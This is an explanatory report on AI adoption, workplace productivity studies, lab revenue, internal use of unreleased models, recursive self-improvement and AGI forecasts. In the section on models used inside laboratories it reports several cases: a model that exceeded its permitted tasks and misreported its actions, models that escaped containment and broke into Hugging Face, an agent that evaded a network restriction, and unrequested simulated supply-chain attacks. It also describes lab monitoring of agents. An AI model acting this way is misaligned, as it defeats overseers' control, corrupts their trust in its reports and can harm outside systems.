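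Comparing adoption at work is more informative than including home use, because chatbots are much easier to get than early personal computers were. At work, AI adoption is level with that of early personal computers, whose effect on productivity was slow to appear.

At least 700 million people worldwide were using leading AI systems each week by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A weekly user may ask one question or work with an AI agent all day, so these counts are a poor measure of how much people use AI.

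### Why estimates run from 18% to 90%

The table shows American estimates from around the end of 2025, except for the last row. That row comes from Google's 2025 DORA report on software development, as cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

| Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | AI in any business function | 18% |
| Firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
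| Workers | At least some of their work is done with AI | 21% |
| Workers | They use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers, by employer | The employer uses language models | 54% |
| Workers, by employer | The employer uses any kind of AI | 78% |
| Software developers | They use AI tools | 90% |

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but provide 56% of the jobs. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% measured by firms and 56% measured by jobs.

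The 54% and 78% come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's executive survey, which counts jobs. Allen thinks the difference in what is counted explains a considerable share of the gap with the Census survey. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the bureau's own answers by employment and gets only 32%. Weighting therefore explains about 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%.

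The rest of the gap has several possible causes. Executives may know more about what their firms do, or may feel pressure to report using AI. Census respondents may leave out minor uses because the survey used to ask only about production, and about one in ten say they do not know whether their firm uses AI.

Estimates of how many workers use AI also depend on how the question is worded. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 21% of workers do at least some of their work with AI. The 41% figure comes from a survey question that reads, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Someone who asks a chatbot to check an email once a month could truthfully answer yes to that question without feeling that AI does any of their work.

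These figures are all correct, but they are not interchangeable. A forecaster who compared 18% from one survey in 2025 with 41% from another in 2026 would conclude that adoption had more than doubled, when it might not have changed.

### How much of the work involves AI

Light use is the most common. In November 2025, 35% of American workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 12% had used it daily. By the second quarter of 2026, the weekly share was nearly four in ten, according to a tracker by the writer Dror Poleg. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of respondents typically used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

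The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

Bick and colleagues estimate that between 1% and 5% of all working hours involved generative AI in late 2024. They also ask respondents how much time AI saves. The St. Louis Fed's FRED data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* gives the answers as a share of all working hours, including those of people who never use AI.

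| Quarter | Working hours saved | In a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 1.6% | 39 minutes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.7% | 42 minutes |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | 52 minutes |

If workers used all the time AI saved them in early 2026 to produce more at their usual rate, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without it. Roughly 0.6 percentage points of that would have come in the previous year, a noticeable addition to a rich economy's growth. But these figures rest on workers' own estimates, and some of the saved time may go to longer breaks or unnecessary tasks.

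Firms also tend to start with a few uses. The Census Bureau's supplement on AI covers 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that use AI do so in only one to three of them. Two thirds say AI only helps people with their tasks and does not replace tasks or create new ones.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning that they had gone beyond pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many firms are therefore expanding their use of agents before they can see a financial return. This is consistent with the early stages of a slow reorganisation, but also with a technology that disappoints.

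### What revenue adds

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of people who use it. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is close to $70 billion by the latest estimate, which comes from an Axios report that relies on unnamed sources (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026).

| Company | Annualised revenue | When | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $6 billion | 2024 | OpenAI's finance chief |
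| OpenAI | over $20 billion | 2025 | OpenAI's finance chief |
| OpenAI | over $40 billion | August 2026 | Press reports |
| OpenAI | nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | Unnamed sources, via Axios |
| Anthropic | over $65 billion | July 2026 | One unnamed source, via Reuters |

Only the first two figures come from the company. A rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in about six weeks would be extraordinary, so the two estimates may use different definitions, or one of them may be wrong.

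Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that is much more than it received over the past year. If revenue grew smoothly by a factor of 3.5 in twelve months, the year's actual revenue would be 57% of the annualised figure.

Even by the lower estimate, OpenAI's revenue about doubled in well under a year, while the time American workers said they saved grew by a third. Some of the difference may come from other countries or from private subscriptions. Higher spending by existing users probably explains a lot of it. He and colleagues studied a software company that pays for AI coding tools without a spending limit. Its spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

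Spending $856 a month on a developer's AI use comes to a little over $10,000 a year. About 6.3 million developers at that level would supply $65 billion in annual revenue, and they would be less than 1% of the people who use leading AI systems each week. Most developers spend far less, and Anthropic has other customers, but the calculation shows that very high revenue is possible without heavy use in most jobs. Allen likewise suggests that a few fields such as software engineering might buy enough AI to justify the investment in it, but he says the question needs more research.

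Fast revenue growth is evidence against the idea that AI use can only grow slowly. Customers pay for many AI services by the unit, so if revenue doubles while prices are stable or falling, consumption has at least doubled. Fast revenue growth does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that reorganising work across the economy will take decades, because revenue could rise for years while most firms work much as before. In the catch-up model from the previous section, use can also grow very fast while remaining a small share of what is feasible.

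Sales figures would be stronger evidence against their forecast if they showed similar growth in hospitals, insurers and government offices, but neither company's total can show this without a breakdown by industry. Revenue also measures what customers pay rather than what they gain, and a firm may spend heavily on AI for a year before deciding whether it was worth the money.

### Trials with and without AI

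Software is the best place to look for those gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In the summer of 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers the same complex task. Those with AI features finished about 21% faster, although the margin of error was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*).

METR's trial in early 2025 used developers' own work. Sixteen experienced programmers who contributed regularly to well-known open-source projects listed 246 tasks they intended to do, typically about two hours long, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, as METR reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

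The random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers, tasks and tools, but the plausible slowdown ranged from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an AI tool. Someone starting a new project with the same tool might have gained a lot.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The results moved towards a speed-up.

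| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer ranges include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, so the trial lost some of the people who expected to gain most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

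One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. With AI the ten tasks take 20 hours, and without it they take 38, so AI saves 47% of the time. If the developer leaves the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. It also thinks AI sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of how much more. Some participants also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Finding a comparison group willing to work without AI gets harder as the tools improve.

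### A company that tried to double its output

Field studies avoid that problem by observing people who choose their own tools, but they lack random assignment. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

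He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

That increase also includes the effects of other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of 1.46.

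Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI. The rest of the gain built up with continued use. On a less strict comparison, the estimated effect grew from 1.51 times after three months to 1.99 times after nine. A trial lasting a few weeks would miss most of this later gain.

The 1.46 figure may be too high because productive developers also produce more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output. It could be too low if AI also changed how quickly everyone else's work moved through the company. Two methods that compare each adopter only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level.

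The researchers could not tell whether developers improved through practice or because the models got better. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during the study, while use was climbing steeply. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. This makes it hard to use workplace results to infer how fast AI capabilities are improving.

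The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working on more days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The weaker result in older projects fits METR's early trial, in which the projects were mature.

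Reviewing the new code was harder. The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote comments | 39% | 21% |

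Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, though reversals would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain. The researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry because conditions at the company were close to ideal, with new projects, unlimited AI budgets and a strong push from management.

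### From code to finished software

Pull requests are still an intermediate product, but customers receive a release, which is a packaged version of the software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

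| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The increase in lines of code would suggest that AI is revolutionizing software, but the smaller increase in releases suggests only that it is a useful tool. The study's often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity refers to commits.

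Such a large gain can shrink when coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent on coding and 70 on planning, testing, review and everything else. If AI makes coding five times faster, the release takes 70 + 30/5 = 76 hours, so releases come only 1.3 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the other work would still take 70 hours, so releases could come at most 1.43 times as fast.

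| What changes | Hours per release | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding is twice as fast | 85 | 1.18 |
| Coding is five times as fast | 76 | 1.32 |
| Coding is five times as fast, but a 20-hour review takes 20% longer | 80 | 1.25 |
| Coding is five times as fast and the review takes half as long | 66 | 1.52 |

The fourth row resembles the company in He and colleagues' study, where pull requests labeled as AI-written spent about 20% longer in review than others of the same size. The last row shows why better AI could still produce a large gain. Once coding takes only six hours, further progress depends on speeding up the other stages, so an AI reviewer might help more than a better AI programmer.

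Demirer and colleagues use a more general model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without a matching amount of human effort. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If code and effort have equal weight at one stage, the model gives

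output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. Most of the benefit therefore comes early, and a further leap in coding ability adds little unless AI also takes over some of the human effort.

The study's controls come from a year earlier, so any unrelated change in how people use GitHub could look like an effect of AI. The researchers checked for this error by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. Their GitHub data also come mainly from public projects and leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

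*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science*, estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American developers contributed to GitHub, and that it had raised quarterly output by 3.6%, a much smaller gain. The 3.6% figure spreads the gain across heavy users, light users and people who use no AI, while the GitHub estimates by Demirer and colleagues are for a developer who adopts several generations of tools.

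The gains shrink again when software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues tracked four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less so in Google's Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users.

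The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take longer than three months to find users. People also have limited time for apps. Together, the studies show a rise in the supply of software but don't yet show that the public benefits much from it.

### Where the measures disagree

People who use AI at work report larger gains than most studies have found. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had helped them. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

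The difference arises partly because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. Counting this as nine hours saved would overstate the benefit, because the researcher would not have built the chart without AI, and it may matter little to the project. In a separate analysis, METR estimated that AI cut the time for assisted tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13 among seven of its own staff, and treated these figures as a soft upper bound on the benefit.

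Even the estimates of value may be too high. The respondents recalled that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a time when METR's trial was finding that it slowed experienced developers down. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had also overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. In the later survey, METR's own staff, who knew about that error, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so.

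The surveys and field studies agree more on direction. Both suggest that AI helped programmers more in 2026 than in 2025, and METR's second trial provides weak evidence of the same trend. Both also find larger gains among people who use AI more, though these people may have been more productive to begin with. They disagree about whether senior programmers gain more than junior ones. *Who is using AI to code?* finds that the benefits went to senior developers, while He and colleagues find no clear difference between junior and senior engineers.

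The biggest conflict is between AI revenue, which has multiplied, and the share of working hours that AI saves, which has risen slowly. Both could be accurate if most of the new spending comes from programmers and other heavy users. The worker survey can test this because it tracks computer and mathematical occupations separately, as FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* explains. If AI-assisted hours are rising several times as fast in those jobs as elsewhere, revenue can keep growing for some time without much change in the rest of the economy. Otherwise, either workers are underestimating how much they use AI or customers are paying much more for each hour of help.

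## Models used inside laboratories before or without general release

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own models, and they usually start using a model before anyone else can. A model can therefore change how a laboratory works while the public has little or no access to it. This internal use brings in no revenue, and surveys of ordinary firms do not cover it.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

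In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI staggered the releases to give researchers time to study misuse of each version before the next one came out.

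When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the caution worked or that the danger was small. By then two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI could delay only the release of its own version.

OpenAI later made this approach a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people and governments can try each system and adjust to it, and the developer learns from failures it would not have found in the laboratory. This assumes that each release is a modest step and that society adapts before the next one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a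 whole day to say hello, and doubts that they can keep up.

Iterative deployment is also a reason not to withhold models for long. If capability rises 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a developer releases a model every two months, each release adds a little over two points. If the developer releases nothing for a year, the next release adds all 14 points at once.

Withholding a model also does little to slow the field if a competitor releases a similar one. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its first Claude for about six months, before ChatGPT existed. Chatbots spread anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

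### Limited releases in 2026

| Model | Who got access | Stated reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, from April | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some organisations from 3 September, then paying users; strongest cyber functions for a small group | "Critical" cyber capability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No public release; OpenAI shelved the October launch on 28 September | Exceeded its authority and misreported its actions |

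Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations that build or defend widely used software so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This is staged release in its original sense, where a model goes first to a specific group that needs time to prepare.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sooner and to more people. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level could find new vulnerabilities and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI still planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT users within days of the first release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to loosen those limits through a separate programme, Daybreak.

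The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, reaching its targets through software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These results show why the filters mattered, but they don't measure how often the released version would behave this way.

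OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a different problem. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the task it was permitted to do. OpenAI had made it less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. A gain in capability can therefore directly delay deployment, because a more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to do something its user would have forbidden.

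The delay kept OpenAI out of the lead only briefly. By November, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had one of the two highest scores on the ECI.

None of these cases shows how much harm the limits prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened after an immediate general release. A few well-publicised decisions are also weak evidence of how often developers hold models back, since a company can delay a model without saying so.

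### Use that does not wait for release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians could use the results without access to the model.

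Models can also cause harm outside the laboratory before release. In July, two OpenAI models escaped containment during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, Mint reports. A staged release could not have prevented either incident, because both happened before release.

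Developers can limit internal use too. After the September incident, OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. But Jain's comments suggest that the standard for release is higher than for internal use. She said OpenAI wants its models to be safe in both settings, but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

Internal use has grown quickly. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. In September it announced it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. More than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net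 Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Press headlines about the report differ. The Next Web ran *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's headline put the share at more than 90%.

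The difference matters because total output also grew. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the engineers were still writing 1.6 times as many as before, and all of Claude's code was additional. If Claude wrote 90%, the engineers were writing 20% fewer than before. Neither figure measures how much of the code was useful. Anthropic reports that human review has become the bottleneck, as it did at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

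In September Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the results for August 2026.

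| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AI leads (AL4) | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
| AI collaborates or leads (AL3 and AL4) | over 90% |
| AI works fully autonomously (AL5) | none in any area measured |

The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the laboratory advances. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time. If AI makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the work on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast, and the remaining 10% does not change, the total time falls to

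0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10 = 0.55

of what it was. The laboratory would work about 1.8 times as fast, even though AI took part in nine tenths of the work. This helps to explain how the index can coexist with another of Anthropic's findings, that it has seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

All these figures are self-reported. Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements. A newer Claude might rate the same work differently, which would look like a change in how much work is automated. Anthropic also has competing incentives, because a high number could help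 it sell Claude to other companies but could also lead to regulation.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of those. Few of Anthropic's customers are likely to have deployed AI this heavily, and Anthropic did not wait for them to do so.

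### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the next model should speed it up more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues even if the laboratory adds no people or chips. In their simplest calibrated model, the condition is

*r* · *e* · *s* > 1

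Here *r* is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *e* is the proportional increase in research effort that results from one more ECI point, and *s* is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

The paper sets *r* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It sets *s* at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The feedback therefore sustains itself if *e* is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point.

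Nobody has measured *e* well, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview system card estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The researchers also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

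The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the formula's results for several productivity gains over the same 16 points. The middle column uses the paper's assumption about algorithmic efficiency, and the last column uses the highest estimate the paper cites. In both columns, research effort triples each year.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Feedback if efficiency triples each year | Feedback if efficiency rises tenfold each year |
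|---|---|---|
| × 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| × 2 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| × 4 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| × 12 | 1.01 | 2.12 |

If the value is below 1, the feedback dies out, but AI research can still move quickly as long as the supply of people, chips and money keeps growing. With the fourfold gain, whether the value is above or below 1 depends on which of two published estimates of algorithmic progress is used.

Averaging over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled during the last four points, the feedback over that stretch would be 1.13, even under the paper's own assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is evidence only that the feedback has probably averaged below the threshold since early 2025.

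Even if an acceleration began, it might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute to zero would halve the total, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other. Some improvements are also limited. For example, low-level programs that use a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double in speed.

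Research also needs experiments. The paper cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas but the laboratory can test only twice as many, most of the ideas have to wait to be tested.

The paper's distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters most for how progress relates to deployment. The feedback requires AI to get better only at AI research, much of which a computer can check automatically, and not at other work such as running a hospital ward. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster inside a laboratory while the economic value of AI grew slowly. However, a narrow system might also discover a method that made models better at everything.

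### The dispute over pacing

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next generation of AI. He also cites the attack on Hugging Face and worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

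Public test scores do not clearly confirm such an acceleration. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score in September was close to the earlier trend, and the best score in November was in the upper half of the expected range. But Amodei can see models that outsiders cannot, and a change inside a laboratory would appear in public scores only after a release. The productivity estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation dates from the spring, so it does not test his claim about the summer.

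Amodei wants developers to give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. He does not propose to halt training, and he expects progress to "still seem fast". He argues that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make models safer. He rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them.

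OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed in the right direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said research itself was unlikely to slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

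Musk's alternative would widen the gap between what laboratories have and what everyone else can use. It would work if the main danger came from the public misusing a model, but it would not address Amodei's concern about Hugging Face, where the agents did the damage during the developer's own tests.

Others saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and so did Altman, despite his support for the essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns. This view assumes that each company can notice a dangerous capability and stop in time, even if its competitors do not. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra two weeks later is some evidence that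 companies can do this, but the incident on 20 September shows that a company may find a problem only after a model has acted.

President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which equates winning with having the most capable model, even if most of the economy has yet to use it. Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei does want to keep China behind, and supports limiting its access to advanced chips.

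A slowdown at the frontier might do little harm to most businesses. An opinion piece in The National argues that companies have a large backlog of uses for the models they already have, and that a pause would give them time to redesign their work. It cites an estimate that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of American working hours by August 2025. In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), a Fortune commentary, board adviser Ryan McManus urges companies outside the laboratories to speed up. But he also describes how Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated systems meant to replace veteran engineers, found that quality fell short, and rehired engineers to train the systems.

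Both commentaries assume that firms can keep catching up without better models. That is plausible for a company that has barely redesigned its work, but less so where current models are too unreliable for the job. A slowdown could also reduce funding for AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that even minor obstacles to deployment would slow revenue growth and therefore further investment in computing power. A laboratory that relies on revenue from customers can withhold its best models only for a limited time, unless investors fund the delay.

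Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could settle some of the factual disagreement by checking whether Claude leads a quarter of the research and how much computing power and money go to AI agents, human researchers and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. Without those figures, nobody outside the laboratories can tell how close the feedback is to sustaining itself.

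## What forecasters predicted and how the distinction changes a forecast

Most forecasters have had to work without those internal figures. They extrapolate trends, survey experts, write dated scenarios or pool many people's estimates on a platform. Forecasters using different methods often predict different events.

| Method | What the forecast usually covers |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating a trend | Capability, if the trend is a test score; a mixture of capability and deployment, if it is revenue |
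| Surveying experts | Whatever the question describes, as each expert understands it |
| Writing a dated scenario | A mixture of test scores, sales and politics |
| Pooling forecasts on a platform | The event in the platform's rules, often a set of tests |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

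### Extrapolating a trend

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when AI would become an "Automated Coder", so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. They assume that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. The time left is then

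*d* · log₂[(*u*_goal − 1)/(*u*_now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a goal of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed, which is the speed-up minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs from the same post.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
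| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The speed-up of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial with programmers, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. Long extrapolations magnify such differences. Over two years, the time horizon would grow 13-fold at METR's slowest doubling time and almost 300-fold at its fastest.

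The AI Futures Project also extrapolated time horizons and revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. Revenue also depends on prices, chip supply and customers' decisions, so it is not a pure measure of capability.

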